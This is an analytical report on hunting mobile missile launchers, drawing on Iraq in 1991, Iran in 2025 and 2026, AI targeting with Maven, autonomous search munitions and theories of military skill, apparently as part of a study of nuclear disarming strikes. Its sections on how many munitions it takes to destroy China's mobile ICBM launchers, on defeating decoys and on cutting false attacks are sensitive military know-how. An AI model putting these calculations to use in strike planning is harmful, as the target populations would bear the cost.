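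New codes can also cut off an enemy's access, as the fourth Enigma rotor did for ten months. But the defender has to know or suspect that the old ones have failed. German commanders investigated Enigma's security several times and wrongly decided it was safe, partly because they could blame their losses on radar, aircraft or spies. Replacing codes also takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, while Britain expects its highest-priority systems to finish moving by the end of 2030. The NSA says some equipment may be hard to update and might need replacing.

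A defender that discovers a leak can use it to feed the attacker false information. In 1943 the British left false invasion plans on a corpse off the coast of Spain, and decoded German messages later showed that the Germans had believed them. A navy could plant false patrol orders in the same way. If an attacker held patrol orders for five SSBNs, and each order had an independent 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that all five were genuine would be 59 percent. A capable analyst could catch some of the fakes by comparing the orders with sonar contacts and satellite images, but that would require sensors in the right places.

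Attackers usually have to protect their sources, which limits how they can use them. The Allies sometimes sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a target they already knew about from decoded messages, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft. A government planning a single disarming strike would have less reason to protect its source. But it would have to first use the source against the whole fleet at once, without knowing whether all the information was true.

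A submarine's position also goes out of date much faster than its orders do. Bletchley Park often needed a day or more to decode a message, but the delay did not always matter because U-boats could wait in the same patrol line for days. A two-day-old position would be far less useful against an SSBN, which even at five knots could by then be anywhere within an area of about 620,000 square kilometers. If the submarine keeps radio silence, codebreakers cannot get a newer position from its messages.

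## Wartime hunts for mobile missile launchers

Iraq's missile crews avoided radio in the 1991 Gulf War and took their orders by landline and courier, so the American-led coalition had to search for their launchers. Israel hunted Iranian launchers in June 2025, and the United States and Israel did so together in 2026. None of these launchers carried nuclear weapons, but the three campaigns are the closest thing yet to a real test of finding and destroying a mobile missile force.

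### Iraq, 1991

Iraq fired at least 88 Scuds, a type of short-range ballistic missile, at Israel and the Arabian Peninsula. The coalition expected the attacks on Israel to come from 28 fixed launch positions in Iraq's western desert and bombed those first, but Iraq used only mobile launchers. Kipphut (2003), in *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts*, reports that Iraq had 36 mobile launchers, of which 33 worked. Prewar estimates had ranged from 12 to 22.

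The coalition made 1,460 strikes on Scud-related targets, but only about 15 percent were on what aircrews took to be mobile launchers. Half were on fixed sites or possible hiding places, such as highway overpasses, and most of the rest were on factories and support facilities. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives a higher figure of 2,493 sorties, but such counts include support flights and patrols that found no Scuds and bombed something else.

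Aircrews and special forces claimed to have destroyed about 100 launchers. Kipphut reports no technical evidence that they destroyed even one. The US Department of Defense, citing the Air Force's official Gulf War Air Power Survey, says that most and possibly all of the 100 launchers that aircraft reportedly struck were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds to the sensors. UN inspectors could not tell the best decoys from real launchers at more than 25 yards. Some launchers may still have been destroyed, because Iraq admitted after the war to only 19 of the 36 in Kipphut's count. The other 17 may also have been hidden or never have existed.

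Better use of analysis would have helped a little. Planners assumed they would get one to three hours' warning of each launch. In December 1990 the Defense Intelligence Agency told them that the launcher crews had dispersed, would need no more than an hour to fire, and would not give the expected clues. The agency was right, but the planners prepared no search for mobile launchers until Scuds hit Israel.

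The main problem was the sensors, which an earlier start would not have solved. In a prewar test, aircrews found it almost impossible to pick out a launcher at night, even when they had its exact coordinates. More than 80 percent of the wartime launches took place at night, and Iraqi crews could drive away within minutes. Patrolling aircrews saw 42 launches but located a target well enough to attack in only eight cases.

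Iraqi missile launches fell from 4.7 a day in the first week to 1.5 a day over the rest of the war, though they rose again near the end. The hunt probably caused part of the decline by forcing crews to hide.

Kipphut compares the hunt with Allied attacks on German V-1 and V-2 missiles in the Second World War. The Allies flew about 69,000 strike sorties, which delayed the first launches by three to six months. But Germany then used small, camouflaged sites to launch an average of about 80 missiles a day in the summer of 1944. Even that many sorties could not make up for not knowing where the launchers were.

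### Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the war lasted 12 days. After only a few days, the Israeli Air Force claimed that it controlled the air over Iran and had destroyed 120 launchers, according to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025). By June 24, the Israeli military estimated that it had destroyed about 250, or two-thirds of the prewar force, and that 100 were left, according to JINSA's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates* (2025). Israeli media reported 150 to 200.

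The only independent count is much lower. Militarnyi's *Israel Destroys at Least 44 Iranian Ballistic Missile Launchers* reports that an analyst known as Elmustek found at least 44 launchers hit in footage the Israeli military released. This is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because it leaves out strikes that Israel did not film or publish. But some of the 44 could have been decoys, since the analyst could not identify the model of most of them.

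BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* notes that the footage of the strikes clearly came from armed drones, not jets, and that most of the launchers seemed to have unfired missiles on board. Iranian fire fell from 120 missiles on the second day to 22 on the last. Israel might have done better. Binnie (2025), in *Israeli targeting of Iran's ballistic missiles raises questions*, points out that Israel at first left some known missile bases alone while bombing targets that posed no immediate threat.

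Eight months later, Israel estimated that Iran had 470 launchers. If both Israeli figures are right, Iran added 370 in that time by building, repairing or digging out launchers. Israel may instead have overestimated its success in June, or included more types of launcher in the later figure.

### Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and bombed it for about 40 days. Ynet's *Iran's 'missile cities' becoming 'fatal mistake' as US, Israel hunt launches* reports that jets and armed drones circled over dozens of underground missile bases and hit launchers as they came out of the tunnels to fire. Some of these launchers were certainly destroyed. To Vima's *Iran's underground missile cities have become one of its biggest vulnerabilities* describes a satellite image of a reddish plume beside a wrecked launcher near Shiraz, a sign that nitric acid was leaking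 from a real missile.

The total is much less certain. The table applies four estimates to Israel's prewar figure of 470 launchers. The March estimates come from CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* and from *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran’s missile launchers still intact*. The April estimates come from Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues' *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. The May estimate comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026).

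| Estimate | Share of launchers | Launchers Iran had left, out of 470 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, March | 60–70% destroyed or disabled | 141–188 |
| Israel, early April | 20–25% operational | 94–118 |
| US intelligence, early April | About 50% intact | 235 |
| US intelligence, early May | About 70% still in the field | 329 |

The two April estimates differ partly because Israel did not count launchers trapped underground as survivors, while the American figure may include them. This difference in counting does not explain why the American figure rose by almost 100 launchers in a month. Iran may have repaired damaged launchers after the ceasefire, or the April estimate may have been too low. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said such estimates "can be extremely low confidence even with all the classified information," quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands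 of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

The US defense secretary said on March 19 that Iranian ballistic missile attacks were down 90 percent since the start of the war. *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out*, from JINSA, attributes the decline mainly to the loss of launchers, which it estimates at about 75 percent. CSIS says that Iran may also have been saving missiles and protecting its remaining launchers, and that the killing of its leaders may have disrupted its chain of command. The firing rate is therefore a poor measure of how many launchers the attackers destroyed.

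Iran kept launching missiles throughout the war. Residents of Yazd, where Iran has a missile base inside a granite mountain, said the base kept firing until the last moments before the ceasefire, according to The Irish Times' *Inside Iran's underground missile cities* (2026). A resident of Kermanshah province said missiles were often launched from a site only a few hours after aircraft had bombed it. In another case, nearly three weeks into the war, a firing team emerged from an area that had been quiet for most of that time (The Jerusalem Post).

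A shortage of weapons explains some of this. American planners knew where many of the underground bases were, but they had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea, so they sealed many tunnel entrances instead of trying to destroy everything inside. Iran has since used bulldozers and dump trucks to reopen 50 of the 69 entrances hit, according to Gulf News' *Analysis of satellite images suggests Tehran has reopened most tunnel entrances*. By early May, American intelligence agencies judged that about 90 percent of Iran's underground missile sites were at least partly usable. Better analysis might have found weaker points to bomb, but planners would still have been short of bunker-busting bombs.

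### What changed after 1991

The coalition controlled most of the air over Iraq in 1991 too, so control of the air can't explain why the later hunts did better. It was still necessary, because surveillance drones are slow and fairly easy to shoot down. Iran brought down several Israeli drones even in 2025. Control of the air also made the 2026 bombing much cheaper. CSIS reports that American aircraft could switch from missiles costing about $3.5 million each to guided bombs costing less than $100,000.

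The clearest improvement is the armed drone. In 1991 a jet had to reach the launch area and find the launcher before it drove off. An armed drone can already be overhead when the launcher appears, so it can fire without delay and its weapon has nearly no distance to travel. Decker Eveleth of the Center for Naval Analyses told the Irish Times that bases near Iran's western border were more vulnerable because drones could wait above them, while bases deeper in the country were harder to suppress.

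If one drone can watch a whole base and needs two others to relieve it, watching 18 bases continuously takes 54 drones. Software that monitors the video could reduce the number of people needed to watch it, but each base would still need a drone overhead.

Where the defenders kept their launchers also made the later hunts easier. Iraq had apparently moved most of its launchers out of their main bases months before the war, so the coalition had to search large areas of desert. Iran kept many of its launchers in tunnel complexes with entrances that satellites could photograph, so its attackers could concentrate on a few dozen places from the first day.

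Agents on the ground may have helped as well. Israeli officials said that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had smuggled drones into Iran and used them against missile launchers and air defenses at the start of the 2025 war. It is unclear how many launchers they hit. But British and American commandos had already hunted Scuds on the ground in 1991, and one team reported finding nine launchers under a bridge.

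AI's contribution is the hardest to isolate, because AI arrived alongside more drones and better sensors, and the enemy used known bases. No public study compares the hunt with and without AI.

### Maven and the first 24 hours

The main American AI targeting system in the 2026 war was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help staff choose targets and assign weapons to them. *Newsweek* reported in November 2026 that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

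CSIS gives the same number for the first day of the war but does not mention Maven. It says American forces worked from a target list that US Central Command had kept for years. The figure is therefore evidence of how quickly the United States could attack places it already knew about, and Maven may have sped up that work considerably. It is weak evidence about whether AI can find a launcher that has moved.

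The pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS attributes the slowdown to aircraft maintenance, tired crews and probably the original target list running out, since staff must identify and check each new target before planning an attack. AI could speed up the checking and planning, but not the maintenance or the crews' rest.

### The school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television report based on American press coverage, Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI.

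The military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls and a soccer field. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent target information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

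The public cannot yet check this account. The Pentagon began an investigation in March, and lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but it had not released them by late November. Without them, nobody outside the government can tell whether Maven recommended the target, failed to flag a problem with it or made no difference.

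If the reported findings are right, the case supports both sides of the debate about intelligence and hardware. The United States already had the information it needed, so a better system could have prevented the strike without any new sensor, by comparing two databases or looking at a recent photograph. But the system the military used let staff act faster on an entry that had been wrong for years. Unlike a school, a mobile launcher moves, so its entry can be wrong within minutes, and correcting it takes a new observation.

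### Differences from a nuclear force

A disarming strike would have to do much better than any of these campaigns. If an attacker destroyed 75 percent of China's 132 established mobile ICBM launchers, the share JINSA gives for Iran, 33 would remain, each with at least one nuclear missile. Destroying 90 percent would leave 13. The 22 missiles Iran fired on the last day of the 2025 war did limited damage because they carried conventional explosives.

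Iran was also an easier opponent than Russia or China would be. Its air defenses failed within days, and drones could then stay over its bases. Its crews had to keep firing for weeks to have much effect, and JINSA points out that every launch gave the attackers another chance to spot a launcher. A nuclear crew might need to fire only once, so an attacker could not count on finding it that way.

A nuclear attacker would not need to locate launchers as precisely as the coalition had to in 1991. Aircrews then usually couldn't find a launcher even when told which square mile it was in. A 100-kiloton warhead could destroy a launcher anywhere within an area of about ten square miles. But the coalition usually had even that rough location only because the launcher had just fired its missile.

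Sealing tunnels might also work better in a nuclear attack than it did in Iran, where conventional bombs sometimes delayed launchers by only a few hours. A nuclear attack could close every known entrance within minutes and do more damage to each. The launchers inside would not have to stay buried for months if the attacker needed only a day to finish its attack.

The opening days of the 2026 war are the part most relevant to a disarming strike. The attackers chose when to start, knew where many of the bases were and had fought Iran's missile force eight months earlier, but Iran still fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days.

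## Studies and trials of munitions that search for their own targets

The drones that hunted launchers in Iran worked best above missile bases the attackers already knew about. An attacker can use a *wide-area search munition* knowing only that a launcher is somewhere in an area. This is a small, expendable missile or drone that flies back and forth over the area, looks for objects that match its stored descriptions of targets, and dives at the first match. Its software does the last part of the tracking, which would otherwise require satellites or drones.

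Search munitions can greatly reduce the number of weapons an attack needs. In an earlier example, a launcher that had been out of sight for an hour could be anywhere within 7,850 square kilometers, and covering that area took about 475 nuclear warheads. If a search munition can examine 100 square kilometers before its fuel runs out, 79 of them could fly over the whole area once.

### Harpy, LOCAAS and recent drones

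The Project on Ethical Autonomy (2015), run by the Center for a New American Security, compares two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so its crew has to fire it at a particular radar. Israel's Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours, long enough to search a wide area for any radar that meets its criteria.

Israel developed the Harpy after attacking air defenses in Lebanon in 1982. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) found only four weapons of this type in service that could find, track and attack targets without human help. All were Israeli, including the Harpy and a later version, the Harop. The Harop also has a mode in which an operator watches the attack and can call it off until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used that mode when it hit six Armenian targets in April 2016. The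 fully autonomous mode seems to be only for attacking air defenses.

The Harpy's record is little evidence of how well a munition could find missile launchers, because the Harpy finds radars by their transmissions. A launcher can stay silent, so a munition has to recognize it by its appearance. The US Air Force tried to build such a weapon, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), between 1990 and 2007. According to FAS's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*, the plan as of 1999 was for a munition that would weigh no more than 100 pounds, fly for half an hour and search about 113 square kilometers with a laser radar. The Air Force hoped to buy 12,000 of them for about $33,000 each.

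In one test, an unpowered LOCAAS released 1.8 kilometers away picked out a Scud launcher from an array of tanks, Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, said it would have scored a direct hit. In a later flight, a powered version flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes and sent an operator reports of the targets it found. Lockheed Martin counted five successful flights by then, one with a live warhead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The tests show that the software could recognize a launcher, but neither report gives the rate at which it mistook other objects for one.

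Neither LOCAAS nor similar British and German weapons entered service. SIPRI attributes this to cost, technical problems and controversy over letting a weapon choose its targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. Horowitz explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that American policy does not require a person to approve each attack, although the directive he discusses dates from 2012, after LOCAAS had ended. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

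Recognition software has since become much easier to build. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says developers can now train an algorithm on very good data about one type of target, such as Russian tanks, and put it on a munition that flies to an area and looks for them. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) reported that a Swedish drone had chosen and bombed a target by itself, though it relied on a map drawn by a person. The Ukrainian news report *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (УНН, 2026) says AI helps drones and missiles recognize targets and navigate despite jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

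Good data on nuclear launchers may be harder to get than data on tanks. The analysts Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argue that there are too few images of launchers to train software well. Kallenborn (2019) replies in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* that spies, satellites and drones can collect more data, and that the public can't judge how much governments already have.

### The cost of a false attack

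A munition that mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher destroys itself and leaves the rest of its area unsearched, whereas a satellite that makes the same mistake can keep searching. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, calculates how much such mistakes reduce a munition's effectiveness.

Suppose one launcher is equally likely to be anywhere in the search area. Let m be the average number of false attacks the munition would make over the whole area if it could survive them. After it has searched a fraction x of the area, the chance that it has not yet made a false attack is e^(−mx). Averaging this over all possible positions of the launcher gives (1 − e^(−m))/m. If the munition recognizes a launcher with probability r when it encounters one, its chance of attacking the real launcher is

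P = r(1 − e^(−m))/m.

The last column of the table assumes that the munition recognizes 90 percent of the launchers it encounters and destroys 80 percent of those it attacks.

| Expected false attacks over the full area (m) | Chance of reaching the launcher before a false attack | Chance of destroying it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 32% | 23% |
| 1 | 63% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 69% |
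| 0 | 100% | 72% |

If the area contains 300 trucks and the software mistakes one truck in 100 for a launcher, m is 3. If it mistakes only one in 1,000, m is 0.3 and the munition is 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Raising the share of real launchers the software recognizes from 80 to 95 percent would improve the munition's chances by only about a fifth. Jacques reports that earlier analyses also found the false-attack rate to be the most important factor in the success of these weapons. The rate also depends on the place, and would be much lower for a Scud launcher in a desert than for a command van near a highway intersection.

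An attacker can also reduce false attacks by using more munitions. If ten munitions each search a tenth of the area, the expected number of false attacks by the one searching the launcher's part falls from 3 to 0.3. Its chance of reaching the launcher rises from 32 to 86 percent, the same as for a single munition whose software made a tenth as many mistakes. In this case, better recognition can replace nine of the ten munitions. Further improvement would add little, because even perfect software could raise the chance only from 86 to 100 percent.

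### Searching 10,000 square kilometers

A launcher traveling at 50 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 10,000 square kilometers about 68 minutes after its last sighting. If each munition can search 100 square kilometers, covering that area in one pass takes at least 100 munitions, however good their recognition software is. With software that makes three false attacks per 100 square kilometers, the attacker would need 1,000 munitions for an 86 percent chance of reaching the launcher. With software that makes a tenth as many false attacks, it would need 100 for the same chance.

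These figures assume the launcher has stopped. If it keeps driving, it can cross a patch ten kilometers wide in 12 minutes and enter one that a munition has already searched. The search is then closer to random, so 100 munitions would have about a 63 percent chance of encountering the launcher. Raising that to 95 percent would take about 300 munitions, even without false attacks.

Better information before the search saves more munitions. Ruling out half the area halves the number needed, and ruling out nine-tenths cuts it to ten. Knowing that the launcher will stay on standard roads helps almost as much as ruling out nine-tenths. At the road density that Li uses for China, 10,000 square kilometers contain about 1,700 kilometers of standard road. At the speed of the LOCAAS test flight, a munition could follow about 148 kilometers of road in half an hour, so 12 could cover all the standard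 roads if they never had to double back. But most of the trucks that the munitions could attack by mistake are on the roads too.

| Situation | Munitions for one pass over 10,000 km² |
|---|---|
| No further information | 100 |
| Analysts rule out half the area | 50 |
| Launcher stays on standard roads | 12 |
| Analysts rule out 90 percent of the area | 10 |
| No further information, and defenses shoot down half the munitions | 200 |

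Attacking a whole force would multiply these numbers. If each of China's 132 established mobile ICBM launchers were in a separate area of 10,000 square kilometers, searching every area once would take 13,200 munitions. At the price the Air Force hoped to pay for LOCAAS, they would cost about $440 million in 1998 dollars, which is cheap for an attack on a nuclear arsenal. If 12 launchers shared each area, the attacker would need about 1,100 munitions, plus a few to replace those that hit launchers before finishing their search.

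Delivering the munitions would be harder than paying for them. FAS lists a planned load of 120 LOCAAS for a B-1 bomber, so 13,200 would fill 110 bombers, more than twice as many B-1s as the US Air Force has. Even 1,100 would need ten. The munition's range is more than 100 kilometers, according to FAS, but many Chinese launchers are based much farther inland, so the bombers would first have to fly through Chinese air defenses. Longer-range missiles could carry the munitions instead. But in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (2007), the think tank CSBA points out that although the United States can easily overwhelm defenses near the aircraft and ships it fires from, the price of such missiles limits how many it can fire at distant targets.

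Kallenborn thinks cheap autonomous drones could overwhelm defenses by their numbers, but acknowledges that an attacker would need enough weapons within range. AI might help by planning better routes or designing cheaper carriers, but the attacker would still have to build the carriers. Steckler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that the US military may adopt AI more slowly in physical systems such as drones than in intelligence analysis.

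### When munitions cooperate

Munitions that communicate can check each other's decisions. Jacques simulated two munitions following the same path, first with each acting alone, then with both having to agree that an object was a target before either attacked. At a rate of five false attacks per 100 square kilometers, cooperation raised the chance of destroying the target from 20 to 49 percent. If each pair's chance of success were independent of the others', an attacker would need about seven pairs for an 80 percent chance of destroying the target without cooperation, but only three with it.

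When false attacks were a tenth as frequent, cooperation slightly lowered the chance of success, from 72 to 70 percent. There were few mistakes left to prevent, and the pair sometimes did not attack a real target because one munition failed to recognize it. Checking targets also requires two munitions over the same ground, so one pass over 10,000 square kilometers would take 200 munitions unless a neighboring munition could leave its own patch to help.

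Two munitions with the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. Jacques gives an example in which a munition attacks 10 percent of the harmless objects it encounters, but the chance rises to 14.5 percent if another munition has already mistaken the object for a target, because the object is then more likely to be of a kind that resembles one. A second munition with a different sensor or approaching from another direction would provide a better check.

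Cooperation among munitions can also make mistakes worse. *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search* (Gillen, 2001) simulated eight munitions searching about 300 square kilometers for eight targets. A munition that found something could call others to attack it. When false attacks were rare, this improved an average of four performance measures by 5 to 7 percent, although the number of different targets destroyed rose by at most 4 percent. When false attacks were common, it did not help and often did harm, because a munition that mistook a harmless object for a target could send others after it. The US Air Force's Golden Horde program later pursued munitions that plan attacks together (*AFRL's New Goal*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

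### Decoys and launchers under cover

Decoys work especially well against weapons that destroy themselves when they attack. If a launcher shares a munition's search area with nine perfect decoys, the munition has a 10 percent chance of attacking the launcher first, however good its software is. If the decoys are imperfect and the software rejects 90 percent of them, the chance rises to about 65 percent. The defender could cut it to 11 percent by using 90 decoys instead of nine.

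A munition gets closer to a decoy than a satellite does, so it may detect flaws that a satellite can't. Good decoys can still be convincing at close range, as UN inspectors found in Iraq. Munitions that communicated could avoid decoys that others had already hit, but the attacker would still lose at least one munition for each decoy that the software could not reject.

Jacques's model includes the chance that the munition has a clear line of sight to its target, which is zero for a launcher in a tunnel. If launchers spend 80 percent of their time in tunnels and come out at unpredictable times, a short search can find on average at most a fifth of them in the open, even with perfect recognition and unlimited munitions. Better prediction of when they will come out could raise that share.

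Otherwise the attacker has to wait. If a launcher comes out briefly once a day at a random time, a munition that can stay over the tunnel for half an hour has a 2 percent chance of being there when the launcher appears. A newer version of the Harpy can fly for nine hours, which would raise the chance to almost 38 percent. But a crew that detected the munition could stay inside until it ran out of fuel.

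## Comparative studies of skill and numbers in battle

A hundred search munitions can perform much better or worse depending on how planners space them, when they launch them and whether the munitions check each other's targets. Political scientists have studied how much this kind of skill matters in ordinary land battles, where they can compare the results with each side's numbers and equipment. These land battles did not involve hunting for hidden nuclear weapons, but there are records of hundreds of them and of only a few real hunts for missile launchers.

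The best-known argument for skill is *Military Power* (2004) by the political scientist Stephen Biddle. Biddle argues that *force employment*, the way an army uses its troops and weapons, explains victory and defeat better than numbers or technology. By 1914, guns were so deadly that crossing open ground in large groups was close to suicide. He argues that armies have survived since 1918 by using what he calls the modern system, in which soldiers spread out, stay hidden or behind cover, and advance in small groups while others fire at the enemy to keep it from shooting back. Commanders arrange their defenses in depth, hold reserves and concentrate their forces only at chosen points.

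The theory predicts that newer weapons will do more and more damage to armies that have not mastered this system, but will make little difference when both sides have mastered it. Many armies never master it, because it is complicated and has political and social drawbacks. For example, it requires trusting junior officers to make their own decisions.

Force employment is therefore broader than analytic ability. An AI system might write a better battle plan in minutes, but troops would still need long training to carry it out. A drone force would have a smaller gap between planning and execution, because software could control the drones directly.

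### Three battles and a simulation

Biddle tested the theory with case studies, statistics and computer simulations. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, says the three cases he chose seem to favor explanations based on numbers or technology. In Operation Michael in March 1918, the German army broke through the British trenches near the Somme with hardly any tanks, after years in which such attacks had failed. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, Britain had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans but failed to break out of Normandy. The third case was the 1991 Gulf War. The reviewer concludes that Biddle's theory did better than its rivals in all three cases, as well as in the statistics and simulations. Passing difficult tests in three cases does not show how often the theory holds.

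The simulations grew out of earlier work on the Gulf War. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) examined the Battle of 73 Easting, in which three American cavalry troops ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard during a sandstorm. One troop, with 9 tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles, destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armored vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, Iraq had lost 113 armored vehicles, while Iraqi fire had destroyed one American vehicle.

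Researchers reconstructed the movements of every vehicle in the battle, minute by minute. Biddle could then change one factor, such as American technology or Iraqi mistakes, and rerun the battle in a computer simulation. One Iraqi mistake was to heap sand around the tanks instead of digging them in, which made their positions easier to see and did not stop American shells. Biddle concluded that without such mistakes, coalition casualties in the war would probably have reached or exceeded prewar forecasts, despite the new technology. Coalition losses would also have been higher if the Iraqis had made the same mistakes but the coalition had lacked the new technology.

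This explanation differs from Aschenbrenner's, which credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Biddle's best evidence that technology alone doesn't explain the outcome comes from the war itself. Most of the US Marines' tanks were a 1960s model without thermal sights or the newest armor, but the Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army did, even though some of the Iraqi heavy divisions they met fought back. Skill and technology seem to have multiplied each other's effects in 1991, so neither could easily have replaced the other. The simulations are weaker evidence because their results depend on the rules the programmers chose, and Biddle acknowledges that they are less realistic than actual events.

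### Wealth, numbers and missing battles

Biddle claims that the standard measures of a country's military capability predict winners no better than a coin flip. By contrast, Henderson and Bayer found in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* that relative military capability had the largest effect on who won wars between states, followed by wealth and then democracy.

The studies disagree partly because they define success differently. The Soviet Union won its 1939–40 war against Finland but suffered more than five casualties for each one it inflicted. Its army would rate as effective in a study that counts only winners but as poor in one that compares casualties. For an attacker trying to eliminate a nuclear arsenal, success depends on the share of enemy weapons that survive, which neither kind of study reports.

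Other researchers have studied where skill comes from. Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, attribute the apparent battlefield advantage of democracies largely to better-educated people, good relations between civilian leaders and officers, and Western culture. Michael Beckley argued in a 2010 paper that economic development matters most. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), this implies that future military powers may be rich without being democratic. If Beckley is right, it is harder to separate skill from hardware, because a rich country can afford both better training and better weapons.

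In 2012, Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tested the modern system more directly and found that armies that used more of it were more likely to win. One weakness is that they chose decisive battles already knowing how each war had ended. They also recorded only victory or defeat, not losses. China won the battle of Lang Son against Vietnam in 1979, for example, but its losses helped persuade it not to continue to Hanoi.

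The data limit all of this research. The database behind many of the studies contains 381 battles from only 18 of the twentieth century's 46 wars between states, and it includes just one battle from the Vietnam War. The United States, Israel or Germany fought in 85 percent of the battles. All three have had unusually skilled armies at times, so the data may exaggerate how much skill matters in a typical war.

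### Drones in Ukraine

Biddle applied the same argument to Ukraine in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half. Germany lost 113 percent of its starting number in 1943 alone, which was possible because it kept building more. Few people concluded from those losses that tanks were obsolete.

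Biddle also estimated that Ukrainian artillery, using drones to find targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds. The figure was about two in the First World War and three in the Second. It rose only fourfold in a century because armies adapted by spreading out, hiding and jamming guided weapons. The estimate depends on Ukraine's own count of Russian casualties and on the assumption that artillery caused 85 percent of them.

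Drones have since become much more important. Zagorodnyuk (2026) reports in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's personnel but cause more than 80 percent of enemy casualties. If both figures are right, the average member of a drone unit causes at least 16 times as many casualties as the average member of the rest of the force. This comparison overstates the drone units' contribution, because infantry help them by holding the line and making attackers expose themselves.

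Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, considers this a revolution because established ways of fighting, such as large-scale maneuver, no longer work reliably. But he attributes the drones' success largely to how units use them, in large numbers, over shared networks and with constant changes. Much of that is what Biddle calls force employment. It also takes a lot of hardware. Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025.

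Davis (2025), an American special operations officer, replies to Biddle in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, arguing that cheap drones have changed war permanently. An army can buy more than 130 small attack drones for the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile, so any large group of troops within range is in danger. Davis advises commanders to keep their forces dispersed, bring them together briefly to take an objective and then disperse again. This is close to Biddle's advice, although the two disagree about how much the technology has changed.

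An essay in War on the Rocks raises the possibility that drones dominate partly because the armies they face fight badly. It cites the historian Jeremy Black's remark that "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry." If the same is true of drones, better-trained armies would suffer less from them. The war in Ukraine can't settle the question, because no army with fully modern training and equipment has fought there.

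### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much skill it takes to make up for smaller numbers. Suppose two sides have A and B fighters, who knock out opponents at rates of a and b per fighter. Then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle. The side with the larger product of effectiveness and the square of its numbers therefore wins. Numbers are squared because a larger side fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

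The square law assumes that every fighter can see and shoot at any enemy. If the two sides fight a series of one-on-one duels, strength is effectiveness times numbers rather than numbers squared. The table shows how much more effective the smaller side must be in each case to match the larger one.

| Size of the smaller side | Square law | One-on-one duels |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 times | 2 times |
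| One-third | 9 times | 3 times |
| One-tenth | 100 times | 10 times |

Under the square law, the American cavalry troop's 21 vehicles would have had to be about 11 times as effective as the 69 Iraqi vehicles they destroyed just to fight them to a draw, and about 116 times as effective to win with the loss of only one vehicle. Their real advantage in effectiveness was probably smaller, because they surprised the Iraqis in a sandstorm and did not have to face all 69 vehicles at once. Good tactics can therefore help a small force by creating conditions in which the square law does not apply.

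The law also fails when weapons arrive in bursts. Davis points out that it assumes continuous fire, like that of rifles or tanks, while missiles and drones come in salvos. For such weapons he recommends equations by Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain. In Hughes's basic model,

ships lost = (accurate missiles fired − missiles intercepted) / hits needed per ship.

Suppose two ships each fire eight accurate missiles at four enemy ships before the enemy can fire. If each defender can intercept three missiles, they stop 12 of the 16 and four get through. If one hit disables a ship and each missile hits a different one, the smaller force wins without loss. But if each defender can intercept four missiles, they stop all 16. Better analysis could decide such a battle by helping one side find the enemy first or slightly improve its interceptors.

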